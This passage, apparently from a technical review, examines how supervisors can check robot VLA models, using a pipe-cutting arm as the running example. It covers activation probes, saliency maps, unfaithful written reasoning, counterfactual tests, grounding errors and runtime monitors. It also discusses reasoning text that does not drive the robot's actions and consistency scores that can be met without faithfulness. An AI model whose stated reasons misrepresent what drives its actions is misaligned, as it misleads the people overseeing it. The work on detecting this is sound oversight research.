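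They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs with replaced activations, the arm went to the recorded position and closed on empty air, or picked up the wrong block if one was there. Without the replaced activations, the same model reached for the object in its new position. The experiment therefore shows how rigid a replayed movement is, but is not evidence that the robot normally ignores where objects are.

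### What a supervisor could wrongly conclude from success

Grant and colleagues' tests with changed instructions are more informative about ordinary behaviour because they do not alter the activations. The table shows success rates in simulation. The scene often makes the task obvious in the object tasks, but in the goal tasks the robot could do several different things with the same scene.

| Model and tasks | Correct instruction | Empty instruction |
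|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, object | 100% | 96% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, goal | 98% | 12% |
| π0.5, object | 91% | 32% |
| π0.5, goal | 93% | 6% |
| SmolVLA, object | 89% | 0% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed an instruction when the scene made the task obvious, whereas SmolVLA failed without one. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Changing the name of the object in the instruction made no significant difference to where π0.5's gripper ended up.

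Yet a probe inside the models could tell which type of instruction each of the five VLAs had received with over 99% accuracy. Grant and colleagues conclude that all five encode the instruction, but that four of them give it less weight than the images whenever the scene makes the goal clear. The encoded information can still affect behavior. When the instruction was meaningless filler text, editing one early layer of π0.5 made it complete the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 of 150 for a random edit.

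This is a problem for anyone who wants to show a supervisor what a VLA's activations encode. The line "Instruction understood: cut pipe 14" could correctly describe those activations even if the images alone determine where the saw goes.

Now suppose the supervisor has watched the arm make 20 correct cuts, and the correct pipe was on the left every time. An arm that reads the instruction and finds the correct pipe would have this record, but so would an arm that always cuts the left-hand pipe. Grant and colleagues cite a test by other researchers in which moving the objects reduced π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. In Grant and colleagues' own runs, π0.5 failed all 25 times with one group of starting layouts, and succeeded 23 and 20 times out of 25 with the groups on either side.

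Asking the robot for pipe 15 in the same scene, or moving the pipes in a mock-up, would help the supervisor more than another twenty cuts of the same kind.

Watching the robot also reveals some failures much better than others. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervising a physical robot relied mainly on visible signs such as stopping, slowing down or going back over the same area. The eight participants in *Q-OIL* (2026), who supervised a simulated robot as it learned, also tended to step in when its progress stalled. A robot moving a saw smoothly towards the wrong pipe shows none of these signs. Grant and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in SmolVLA. Replacing activations in its vision-language part made the arm stall, while replacing them in the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place without stalling.

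### Features that researchers can read and change

Other researchers have had more success with narrower questions. Häon and colleagues looked for neurons in OpenVLA associated with words such as "fast" and "slow", which the model had learned before it controlled a robot. They held groups of 10 or 20 such neurons at a fixed value while the robot worked. In simulation, the "fast" groups produced movements that were 28% larger on average than the "slow" groups, although the size of the effect varied widely. The researchers argue that these concepts help cause the model's movements, even though its training included no explanation of what the movements meant.

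Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, combined reading and steering. Their probe estimates a chosen feature, such as how high the arm will lift an object. If the estimate is outside the permitted range, the software makes the smallest change to the activations that brings it back inside:

change = (nearest permitted value − estimate) × w ÷ ‖w‖²

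Here w is the list of the probe's weights and ‖w‖ is its length. On a real arm running π0.5, the method had clear effects over 50 runs of each task:

| Preferred behaviour | Normal model | Reworded instruction | Changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

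The method added only about 1% to the computing time. The results are good evidence that a VLA's activations contain usable information about what the robot is going to do, and they count against any claim that these models are completely opaque. But Buurmeijer and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee safety, and a quarter of the mug runs still ended with a finger in the coffee. The researchers also had to choose each feature in advance and label examples of it. From a probe for "heading for pipe 14", the supervisor could learn which pipe the arm had chosen, but not whether the choice had anything to do with the line being empty.

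Steering can also work without anyone understanding why. Lei and colleagues trained classifiers to separate activations in successful runs from those in failed ones, then pushed π0.5's activations along the directions the classifiers found. Average success on 15 altered tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. They could not assume that pushing away from "failure" would help, so they chose which way to push for each task by trial. They warn that a direction can predict the outcome without causing it.

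*ManipScope* (2026), a set of tests for robot controllers, adds that researchers need to check whether the arm moved towards the new target, because a change in movement alone does not show that an edit affected the robot's goal.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. For the arm, it might highlight pipe 14 and leave the wall behind it dark. Supervisors can read the map without training, so it is tempting to include one in an approval request.

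Researchers can test a saliency map by deletion, blanking out the most highlighted pixels first and measuring how quickly the output changes. Suppose the network's preference for pipe 14 is 0.90. If blanking the most highlighted 5% of the image reduces it to 0.30, while blanking a random 5% leaves it at 0.85, the highlighted pixels matter to the output. Insertion starts with a blank image and restores the most highlighted pixels first. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses both tests, though on models that answer questions about images, not on robots. It also adds noise to the foreground and background separately to see which one the model depends on.

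A map that passes these tests still shows only where the network got its information. Pipe 14 would be highlighted if the network had recognised its label, if it had noticed rust, or if it always cut whatever was in that spot. A supervisor who sees the right pipe highlighted may assume that the robot chose it for the right reason.

### Simple rules fitted to a network

Engineers can also imitate the network with something readable. They record its choices in many situations, describe each situation with named facts, and fit a small set of rules that predicts the choices. For the arm, the result might be:

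```
if the gap is at least 45 cm:     go round
else if gauge 3 reads zero:       cut
else:                             wait
```

The usual measure of quality is fidelity, the share of new situations in which the rules and the network make the same choice. Fidelity is different from accuracy. If the network wrongly cuts a full pipe and the rules predict that it will, fidelity still goes up.

Like the success rates that conformal prediction guarantees, a fidelity of 95% is an average and can hide failures in rare, critical cases. In this invented example, the rules fail in every case that could hurt someone:

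| Situation | Cases | Same choice | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge working | 980 | 950 | 96.9% |
| Gauge stuck at zero on a full pipe | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

Engineers should therefore report fidelity separately for critical situations, and they need many such situations to measure it well. Even if the rules match the network in all of 20 independent cases, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

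Even rules that predict a network's choices with high fidelity may not explain how it makes them. If every drained pipe in the test data was also on the left, the rule "gauge 3 reads zero" would predict the choices of a network that doesn't use the gauge reading. A VLA is harder still to compare with rules because it outputs movements, not choices. Someone must first decide when a batch of 50 movements counts as "cut pipe 14".

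### What a live readout would need

A probe needs one short calculation on activations that a VLA has already produced, so computing speed is not the main obstacle to showing a supervisor what those activations contain. *Progress Probes P^2* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to detect failures while the robot works.

A bigger problem is that the supervisor has too little time to respond. At 15 movements a second, a batch of 50 lasts just over three seconds, far less than the 28 seconds a typical veto took in the earlier example. The robot would have to pause between computing the critical movements and carrying them out. The readout might also come too early to be useful. Buurmeijer and colleagues point out that the way a robot will grip an object may not yet be detectable at the start of a run, and that changing the activations later cannot undo the grip. This is another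 reason for the arm to wait until the saw is in position before it asks the supervisor.

If a screen shows 12 facts and each is right 90% of the time, all 12 will be right only 28% of the time, assuming independent errors. Showing only two or three facts that matter for the cut would be better. Before displaying a fact, engineers should test it with changed instructions and moved objects, and check that changing the corresponding activations changes what the robot does.

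Lu and colleagues have built the closest thing to such a display. It shows a simulated robot's camera picture beside a list of facts read from OpenVLA's activations, and marks each fact green when it becomes true and red when it becomes false. The same facts go to a symbolic program, which could detect contradictions such as a bowl being on a plate and in a drawer at once. Lu and colleagues intended operators to compare the readout with the picture, but they report no test with operators. No published trial appears to have tested whether a live readout like this helps a supervisor stop a wrong action.

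## Robots that write out their reasoning before moving

Developers can train a VLA to produce text before it moves, instead of interpreting its activations. For the pipe-cutting arm, the text might be "Pipe 14 blocks the route and line 3 is empty. Next step: cut pipe 14." A supervisor can read this without special tools. It looks much like a message from a BDI agent, but the BDI agent's message comes from a log of conditions that the program tested, while a VLA generates its text from patterns in its training examples. The VLA's movement might not depend on the text it produced.

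### Training a VLA to alternate text and movement

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, started with π0, a VLA that outputs only movements, and with recordings of a simulated arm doing household tasks. Each recording came with a single instruction, such as to put the soup and the butter in the basket. The researchers added text in four steps:

1. Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, divided each video into subtasks and produced a one-sentence plan for each. The researchers checked the results by hand.
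2. Software inserted a text at the start of each subtask, listing the whole plan, the finished steps and the next step.
3. It put one marker before each text and a different marker before each series of movements.
4. The VLA trained on these recordings until it could produce both. After generating the first marker it produces text, and after the second it produces movements.

Training reduces a combined error:

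total error = 0.5 × text error + 0.5 × movement error

The text error falls as the VLA's text becomes more like Gemini's, and the movement error falls as its movements become more like the recorded ones. The VLA can learn to use its own text when it predicts a movement, but it also has the camera images. If the images are enough to predict the movement, the VLA can ignore the text without increasing either error.

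The example texts are also explanations written after the event. For *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) prepared training data for a driving model in a similar way. They gave Gemini a camera image, the path the car took over the next six seconds and a chart of its speed, and told it to justify the manoeuvre without mentioning the path or the chart. A model trained on such examples learns to produce reasons that suit a movement, whether or not the driver had those reasons.

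### What Gemini Robotics shows its users

In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model to write text at two levels of detail. In one example, a humanoid robot packing objects into a bag writes its next step, picking up a yellow tennis ball with its left hand, and then describes the motion, such as moving its left arm forward. When a water bottle slips from its right hand and lands near its left, the robot next writes a plan to pick up the bottle with its left hand.

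The team measured better progress on multi-step tasks when the VLA produced text first. It also argues that people can use the text to inspect planned actions and predict the robot's next steps, which would improve trust and safety, but it calls the evidence for these benefits qualitative. In a public announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) described the model's explanations as "making its decisions more transparent". The bottle example shows that the text can be updated as events happen, but not that the text directed the hand, because the same camera images could have produced both the text and the movement.

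Gemini Robotics 2 followed on 30 July 2026. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) introduced three models: a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLA, and a smaller VLA that runs on the robot. On its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind claims that the system can explain its approach while it acts, and recommends this for "volatile, hazardous environments". However, Google DeepMind rules out safety-critical work in the planner's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Neither the product page nor Parada's post specifies whether users can read any text the VLA produces before a movement.

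Google has published more about the planner, which breaks a task into steps and leaves the movements to a VLA (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). Developers receive two kinds of output, ordinary text and tool calls, according to Google's *Robotics with streaming*. A tool call is a request for the robot to do something, and it contains the name of a function and its details, such as "navigate" and the name of a waypoint. The developer's own code carries out the request and reports the result.

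The tool call may be more useful to the arm's supervisor than the text around it. If the planner requests "cut" for "pipe 14", the developer's code can hold the request until the supervisor approves it, then pass it on unchanged. The tool call therefore reliably records what the planner ordered. However, it doesn't include a reason for the order, and the VLA that receives it could still guide the saw to pipe 15.

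The supervisor also needs to know which action a piece of written reasoning refers to. According to Hansen and Xu, the planner can work on the next step while the robot is still doing the current one. Google also limits the planner's video to one frame a second, so a description can lag behind a moving saw.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which states what influenced the robot's action. Text can be functional without being faithful. For example, writing "Next step: cut pipe 14" may help a robot arm by dividing a long task into short ones, even if its stated reason, "line 3 is empty", did not influence which pipe it chose.

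In one driving example, a fallen tree blocks the lane. The model writes that the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed, then proposes a lane change. If those reasons are faithful, removing the tree from the image should make the car continue straight.

To find out whether better driving comes with better reasoning, the researchers compared two checkpoints (saved versions) of NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving model. The earlier one had learned from annotated examples, and the later one had also gone through reinforcement learning (training by reward). For each of 200 situations, an annotator looked at the camera image and the reasoning each version had written, and judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had planned a path closer to the expert driver's.

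If the later version drove better because it reasoned better, its driving should have improved mainly where its text was better. Its sideways errors did fall most reliably in those cases, but they also tended to fall where both texts misdescribed the scene and where the annotator preferred the earlier version's text. When the two texts were similar, errors along the direction of travel fell by similar amounts whether or not the texts fitted the scene.

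Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which seems right for 200 situations divided among several categories. Even a strong link would not have proved that the text affected the path, because extra training could improve each separately. To find out whether the text affects the path, researchers have to change the text themselves.

### Changing a written step

The most direct test is to change one written step, keep everything else the same, and see whether the movement changes. For the arm, engineers could do this in a simulator or with the blade switched off:

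1. Save the camera images and the text that ends "Next step: cut pipe 14".
2. Change the last line to "Next step: cut pipe 15" and leave the images alone.
3. Have the VLA produce a movement from the edited text.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the results with unedited runs, because random starting numbers make each movement slightly different.

In simplified notation, the test measures

P(a | do(z = z′), o)

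This is the probability of movement a, given the observation o, when researchers replace the written step z with z′. The "do" means that they set the step themselves. If they waited for the model to write "cut pipe 15" on its own, the images would probably be different too, and either the images or the step could explain the new movement. Foutter and colleagues give the example of replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right". A faithful model must then turn the car right, even if the image suggested staying in the lane.

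The table shows invented results for two versions of the arm, with 100 runs for each edit.

| Edit to the text | Arm whose text is faithful | Arm that ignores its text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 cut pipe 14 | 97 cut pipe 14 |
| "Next step: saw through pipe 14" | 96 cut pipe 14 | 97 cut pipe 14 |
| "Next step: cut pipe 15" | 94 cut pipe 15 | 97 cut pipe 14 |
| "Line 3 contains liquid", after which the VLA produces the remaining text | 92 wait | 97 cut pipe 14 |

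The second row is a control. If a harmless rewording also changed the movement, the arm might be reacting to any unfamiliar text rather than to its meaning.

An arm could pass the third test and fail the fourth if it followed its last line like an instruction but the reasons above that line had no effect. The supervisor could use the text to predict which pipe the saw would cut, but could not rely on the arm to stop if it detected liquid. Engineers therefore need to test the reasons as well as the final step.

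Some VLAs would probably fail this test, since π0.5 nearly always ignored instructions not to do a task in Grant and colleagues' experiments. Those instructions came from outside the model, but a VLA might also ignore its own text when the scene makes one task obvious. The test should therefore use scenes that allow several tasks.

Wu and colleagues note that an outside agent can easily correct a VLA's written plan. A correction works only if the robot's movement follows the new plan, so each successful correction is evidence that the plan has some influence on the movement.

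Foutter and colleagues define this test formally but report no results for their finished planner. They used a related idea to train one of their comparison models, rewarding it more when its planned path was more probable after its own text than after text for a different manoeuvre. By their measure of consistency, its texts were hardly better than those of a model rewarded only for accurate paths (43.9% against 43.4%). That comparison can't show whether the training worked, because a text can influence the path more without agreeing with it more often.

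### Checking consistency from image to movement

Foutter and colleagues instead checked whether the parts of each answer agreed with one another. Their driving model produces a description of the scene, a justification, an action label such as "yield, lane keeping", and a path of 24 points covering the next six seconds. Each check R gives 1 if two parts are consistent and 0 if they are not. The overall score is the product:

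F = R(image, scene) × R(scene, justification) × R(justification, action) × R(action, path) × R(justification, path)

If any check fails, the product is zero. The last check catches a path that fits the action label but contradicts the justification.

In one test, the researchers added a cyclist to a camera image. A model trained only for accurate paths produced text about needing to slow down, then planned to speed up. The table illustrates this case, but its wording and the estimates in the last column are invented.

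| Check | What the model produced | R | Estimated probability of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene | "A cyclist is in the road ahead." | 1 | 0.95 |
| Scene and justification | "The car must slow down for the cyclist." | 1 | 0.90 |
| Justification and action | "Yield, lane keeping" | 1 | 0.95 |
| Action and path | The planned speed rises | 0 | 0.10 |
| Justification and path | The planned speed rises | 0 | 0.05 |

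F = 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 = 0

The text is flawless here, so a supervisor who saw only the text would have no reason to object.

The estimates in the last column come from Pinocchio, a smaller model that the researchers trained to make these checks. Gemini labelled 40,000 examples for it, some of which the researchers had deliberately made inconsistent. In a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check.

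Pinocchio's estimates then became part of the reward for training the driving model. The reward adds the logarithms of the five probabilities, so one very low probability outweighs several high ones. The cyclist case would score −5.5, compared with −0.3 if all five probabilities were 0.95.

The researchers trained the models on data from the United States and tested them on about 20,000 driving situations in Germany. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed each check.

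| Check | Annotated examples only | Also rewarded for accurate paths | Also rewarded for matching reference answers | Also rewarded for accurate paths and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene | 48.0 | 51.7 | 76.9 | 69.2 |
| Scene and justification* | 68.5 | 72.7 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Justification and action | 95.1 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| Action and path | 60.1 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 82.5 |
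| Justification and path | 43.2 | 59.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| All five | 27.7 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 61.4 |

*For these scores, Gemini compared the justification with the camera image, not with the scene description.

Foutter and colleagues report gains of 4% and 18%, which are percentage-point increases from 57.5% and 43.4% to 61.4%. The average path error was slightly higher than for the model rewarded only for accurate paths (4.32 versus 4.17).

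Almost every justification matched its action label, even before the extra training, and most failures involved the image or the path. A supervisor who checks only whether the text makes sense is therefore checking for a rare kind of error.

The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because Gemini produced both Pinocchio's training labels and the final scores. In effect, the model had trained on an imitation of the system that scored it. Of the model's answers, 39% still failed at least one check.

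Passing every check is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. If the image determined the text and the text determined the movement, all three would agree, and a correct judge would find no inconsistency. But they can also agree when the text has no effect on the movement. Suppose the arm always cuts the left-hand pipe. Pipe 14 is on the left, and the text generator has learned to describe cuts of that pipe, so it writes, "Pipe 14 blocks the route. Next step: cut pipe 14." The image, text and movement are consistent, yet the arm would make the same cut if the text were deleted. Rewarding consistency can encourage this, because the score rises whether the movement follows the text more closely or the text predicts the movement better.

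A further experiment suggests that some movements did not come from the written reasoning. The researchers used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and oncoming vehicles, to 66 driving scenes. The model trained for consistency planned a path that responded properly to the hazard in 21 scenes (31.8%), but it identified the hazard and proposed a suitable reaction in its text in only 12 (18.2%). So in at least nine scenes, the model planned a proper response without adequate text, although the text in some of them may have mentioned the hazard vaguely.

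The researchers also report that this model produced text and a path that both fitted the hazard 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo. It did so in 7.6% of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo. These counts are too small to show a reliable difference, and both models failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

### When a correct plan leads to the wrong movement

The opposite problem is a good written plan that the robot fails to carry out. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the robot writes that it will pick up the soup, but its arm picks up the cream cheese. When the tasks matched those in training, the text was correct 100% of the time in one set of tests, and most failures came from the movements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, by contrast, reports that wrong plans and failed movements each caused a 9% failure rate on long tasks.

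Wu and colleagues call this mismatch a lack of faithfulness, but it is different from the problem of invented reasons. An arm could try to follow its text and fail because the pipe is slippery. Their remedy, called SEAL, compares the likely outcome of a movement with the plan before the robot moves:

1. The VLA produces a written plan for the next step, then ten possible series of movements.
2. A simulator predicts the outcome of each series.
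3. A separate vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the predicted final image with the plan and gives a yes or no.
4. The robot carries out the first series that gets a yes.

This improved success by 8% on familiar tasks, to between 94% and 97%. On new combinations of familiar tasks, SEAL did up to 15% better than earlier methods. With a different background and camera angle, it succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 percentage points ahead of the next-best method.

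With ten candidates, the process took 347 milliseconds, mostly spent waiting for the vision-language model, which is short compared with a supervisor's veto window. The need for a simulator is a greater drawback. All the tests were simulated, and SEAL predicted outcomes by running copies of the same simulated world. On a real robot, it would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of the site. If that copy wrongly showed pipe 14 as empty, SEAL would predict a clean result for every cut.

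The checker's mistakes matter more when good movements are rare. Suppose 20% of the candidate movements are good, and the checker accepts 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, it would accept 19 good and 8 bad, so about 30% of the accepted movements would be bad. Wu and colleagues report that vision-language models can misjudge fine contact between a gripper and an object, or scenes where something blocks the view. Both conditions are likely when a saw is against a pipe.

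SEAL could still help a supervisor who has approved "cut pipe 14", because it would reject a movement that the simulator predicts will cut pipe 15. If no candidate movement passes, the arm should stop and ask the supervisor. But SEAL assumes the written plan is correct, so if the plan names the wrong pipe, SEAL will look for a movement that cuts that pipe.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

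Some researchers are replacing written reasoning with vectors, which are lists of numbers that the network passes to its movement stage, partly because generating them can take fewer steps and so less time. A VLA generates text one token at a time. In a hypothetical example where each token or vector takes 20 milliseconds, a 60-token explanation takes 1.2 seconds, while eight vectors take 0.16 seconds.

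Another reason is that words are too coarse to guide movement. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, point out that one written step can cover many batches of movements, so it gives little guidance on the next one. Their VLA first computes a small set of vectors, each of which can depend on the ones before it, then converts them into a standard format and uses them to produce the whole batch of movements. During training, a second copy of the network must also predict the correct movements from the same vectors, which makes them useful to more than the network that produced them.

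On simulated tasks with altered objects, positions and instructions, average success rose from 58% with π0.5 to 64%. The largest improvements came where the robot had to adapt its movement. When objects had moved, for example, success rose from 26.8% to 39.3%. In tests on two real robots, the success rate for individual steps was 40.4% higher than with π0.5 on one and 26.3% higher on the other.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota also left out some connections that would have let the movement stage bypass the vectors. The vectors may therefore influence the movement more than written reasoning does in other VLAs, but a supervisor cannot read them, and the researchers do not translate them into text. They plotted the vectors from repeated runs of different instructions in the same starting scene. An engineer can use the plots to see whether two tasks produce different patterns, but not why the robot prefers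 one pipe.

Engineers could try to turn the vectors back into words. Lu and colleagues' display, which shows facts read from OpenVLA's activations, is a simple version of this. A more ambitious version would use a second network trained to write a full sentence from the vectors. But even if its sentences matched human descriptions well, that network could add "line 3 is empty" only because those words usually accompanied a cut in its training examples. To check, engineers would have to change the part of the vectors that produces the phrase and see whether the arm still cuts. Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress probe predicted progress accurately but failed a test of this kind.

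### What a supervisor can conclude from the text

A robot's written reasoning is more useful for spotting problems than for ruling them out. If the text mentions pipe 14 but the planned path leads to pipe 15, or if it describes a valve as closed when the camera shows it open, something is wrong, and the supervisor can refuse the action without knowing whether the text influenced it.

Agreement is weaker evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 proposed cuts are wrong, and that a consistency check flags 60% of the wrong cuts and 10% of the right ones.

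| Result of the check | Right cuts | Wrong cuts | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 30 | 24% |
| No alarm | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| All proposed cuts | 950 | 50 | 5% |

The check is worth having, because a cut is almost five times as likely to be wrong once the alarm has gone off. But 20 wrong cuts come with text that agrees with everything on the screen. A gauge stuck at zero on a line that isn't empty could easily cause one of these. The image would show the zero reading, the text would describe an empty line, and the saw would go to the correct pipe.

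The supervisor should therefore check the claim "line 3 is empty" against another gauge, the valve or the night shift's notes. This is worth doing even if the claim had no influence on the robot's choice, because the cut is dangerous if the claim is false. But the supervisor should not take a mention of the danger in the text as evidence that the robot considered it, or that the robot would have waited if the reading had been different. Only tests that change the written reasons, run on the same VLA in similar scenes, can support either conclusion.

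## Combining symbolic decisions with neural perception and movement

Many engineers leave the choice of action to a symbolic layer, with neural networks interpreting the camera images and moving the arm, instead of testing whether a VLA's written reasons influenced its choice. In *Intelligent Agents from Symbolic to Neurosymbolic Systems*, Agiollo, Calegari and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as keeping the real-world effectiveness of machine learning while a rational framework guides the decisions. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) reviewed 273 studies that use symbolic methods to explain or constrain neural networks in *Symbols and Neurons*. They classified about 45% as hybrids and found few studies with human participants.

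On the pipe-cutting arm, one network might turn a picture of a gauge into the belief "line 3 is empty". A BDI agent would use that belief to choose pipe 14, and a VLA would guide the saw. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar division, in which a vision-language model describes the starting situation and a symbolic planner searches for a plan that obeys explicit rules.

The supervisor can then read how the robot made its choice, but errors can occur when the robot turns perception into a belief or a command into movement. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, asks whether the robot's internal picture still matches reality and whether its actions had the intended effects.

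### When perception produces a false belief

Grounding is the link between a symbol, such as "line 3 is empty", and the sensor data it is meant to describe. Suppose dirt covers part of gauge 3, and the network reads the needle as zero when the pipe is full:

```
camera   gauge 3 reads 0 bar (confidence 0.97)
belief   line 3 is empty
test     blocks(14, path): true; empty(line 3): true
adopt    cut_pipe(14)
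```

Every line of this log after the first follows correctly, and an explanation based on the log would be faithful, but the arm would still saw into a full pipe.

To expose the error, the supervisor needs evidence that does not depend on the same reading:

| Evidence | Error it could expose |
|---|---|
| The original picture of the gauge, next to the belief | The network misread the dial |
| A second gauge on the same line | Gauge 3 is faulty |
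| The time since the reading last changed | The needle stayed at zero while the line was in use |
| A small, deliberate change in pressure | The needle is stuck and does not respond |

The robot's own actions can also make a belief false. If the arm cuts pipe 13, pipe 14 may sag, and the old map will show it in the wrong place. Quartey's REALM system predicts how a planned action will change its 3D model of the scene, then corrects the affected part before the next instruction. An approval request could show when the software last observed the pipe, so the supervisor would know whether that was before the previous cut.

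Sometimes the software identifies an object correctly but models its shape incorrectly. *TiPToP* (2026) compared a planning system with a version of π0.5 on 28 tabletop scenes. The planning system did worse in both scenes with bananas because it models objects as convex shapes, which fill in a banana's inner curve. If the display drew the modelled shape over the camera image, a supervisor could quickly see this kind of error.

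### When a skill does not do what its name says

The symbolic layer treats "grasp valve" as an action with a known result. The controller that carries it out may instead close the gripper on a nearby cable, or on nothing. If the log records success as soon as the movement ends, the agent will carry on as if it were holding the valve. *TiPToP*'s planning system similarly did not check its progress during a plan, so it could not retry when an object slipped from the gripper.

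A skill that works alone may also fail when it follows another skill. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots controlled by AI-written programs, describes a study in which one picking skill succeeded 96.5% of the time by itself. When an agent combined skills into longer tasks, the robot completed only 19.5% of the planned steps on average. One major cause was that each skill left the scene in a state the next skill was not prepared for. Watching "grasp valve" succeed from a tidy starting position would not reveal this problem.

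Engineers can give each skill conditions to check before and after it runs. For "grasp valve", with invented measurements, the later checks might be:

- The fingers stopped 30 millimetres apart, the width of the valve handle. A gap of zero means the gripper is empty, and 12 millimetres suggests a cable.
- The fingers are pressing on something.
- The object gives slightly when the gripper turns it, as a valve would and a fixed pipe of the same width would not.

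Li and colleagues report that BATON, a system that checks whether the scene is ready before each skill and restores it if necessary, completed 63.5% of long simulated tasks. An earlier system with the same learned controller completed 23.1%. Force readings can matter as much as images. In another study that Li and colleagues cite, programs turned a door handle in 10 of 10 trials with force data and 1 of 10 without it.

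Quartey's PACTS system trains a skill to predict its effects as it produces the movement, so "grasp valve" would also output "valve held". Software can compare this prediction with the force and finger readings. A mismatch is a good reason to stop. The prediction alone is weak evidence that the grasp worked, because it comes from the same model as the movement.

Asking another AI model to judge the result from pictures is not very reliable. In a test of 13 such judges that Li and colleagues describe, the best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77. If it were equally good at both, it would pass 23 of every 100 failed grasps. The survey also describes a system whose checks can return "insufficient evidence" as well as "pass" or "fail". If a check on a valve returns "insufficient evidence", the arm should stop and ask the supervisor.

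### Rules that check each action

A runtime monitor can watch for these errors while the robot works. One type, sometimes called a governor, compares each proposed action with fixed rules, like the layer that Qin and colleagues tested:

```
proposed   cut(14)
rule 1     supervisor has approved cut(14)        pass
rule 2     agent believes line 3 is empty         pass
rule 3     blade within 5 mm of the marked line   FAIL (11 mm)
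result     block the cut and show rule 3 to the supervisor
```

Rule 3 catches a saw that has drifted towards pipe 15 because it uses the blade's measured position. Rule 2 cannot catch the misread gauge because it uses the same belief as the agent, so monitors need their own sensor data wherever possible.

Li and colleagues' SafeHarness adds explicit safety constraints to a robot that uses learned skills. In simulation, it left obstacles undisturbed in 91.9% of runs, compared with 17.1% for π0.5. Agents with the same skills but no harness disturbed obstacles in 56% to 66% of runs, so the harness prevented roughly 86% to 88% of those disturbances. These figures do not include false alarms, and a robot that never moved would score 100%. The warning comes before the arm moves, so the arm can wait as long as the supervisor needs.

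### Temporal-logic checks on written plans

A language model can produce a whole plan before the robot moves, so software can check the order of the steps. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate each plan from ordinary English into a diagram of states and transitions, and the expected behaviour into a temporal logic formula. A model checker then tested whether the plan satisfied the formula.

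With GPT-5, the method had an F1 score of 96.3% on a simplified set of planning problems. F1 combines the share of relevant cases that a method finds with the share of its findings that are correct. For example, a checker that found 96 of 100 faulty plans and wrongly rejected four good ones would have an F1 score of 96%. The score does not separate missed faults from false alarms, a difference that matters a great deal to a supervisor. The check finishes before the robot's first movement, which leaves ample time for a warning.

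The formulas were nearly always grammatical, but Ramani and colleagues leave getting their meaning exactly right to future work. If the model translates "do not cut until the line is drained" as "drain the line at some point", a plan that cuts first and drains afterwards would pass. For critical actions, engineers should write the formulas themselves and use the language model only to translate the plan.

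*VerifyLLM* (2025), which checked robot plans with a small language model, suggests that temporal logic does not always add much. Removing the translation into temporal logic reduced the overlap with correct plans only from 0.183 to 0.178, while removing the language model's check reduced it to 0.072. But that check is not a proof, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to review it. The survey adds that checks on a fixed plan cannot cover steps the agent adds later in response to what it finds.

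### Predicting that a skill will fail

The third type of monitor watches a learned skill in progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues define it as a function that turns everything the robot has observed and done so far into a single score. The alarm goes off when the score first exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these monitors in simulation. One measured the time since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre between checks. With the VLA OpenVLA-OFT, it detected 87.9% of failures and raised false alarms in 7.25% of successful runs. On average, the alarm came at step 133 of 220, which left 87 steps before the run timed out. That would be less than six seconds at 15 steps a second.

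About 14% of the runs failed. In 1,000 runs at these rates, the supervisor would get about 121 correct alarms and 63 false ones, so about a third of the alarms would be false.

Many of the correct alarms would also come too late. The researchers restored saved moments from each failed run and tried to finish the task from there. Only 14 of 66 failures had any moment from which simply continuing had at least an even chance of success. A scripted recovery, which backed the arm off before trying again, raised this to 34. The last such moment typically came at about step 64, long before the average alarm.

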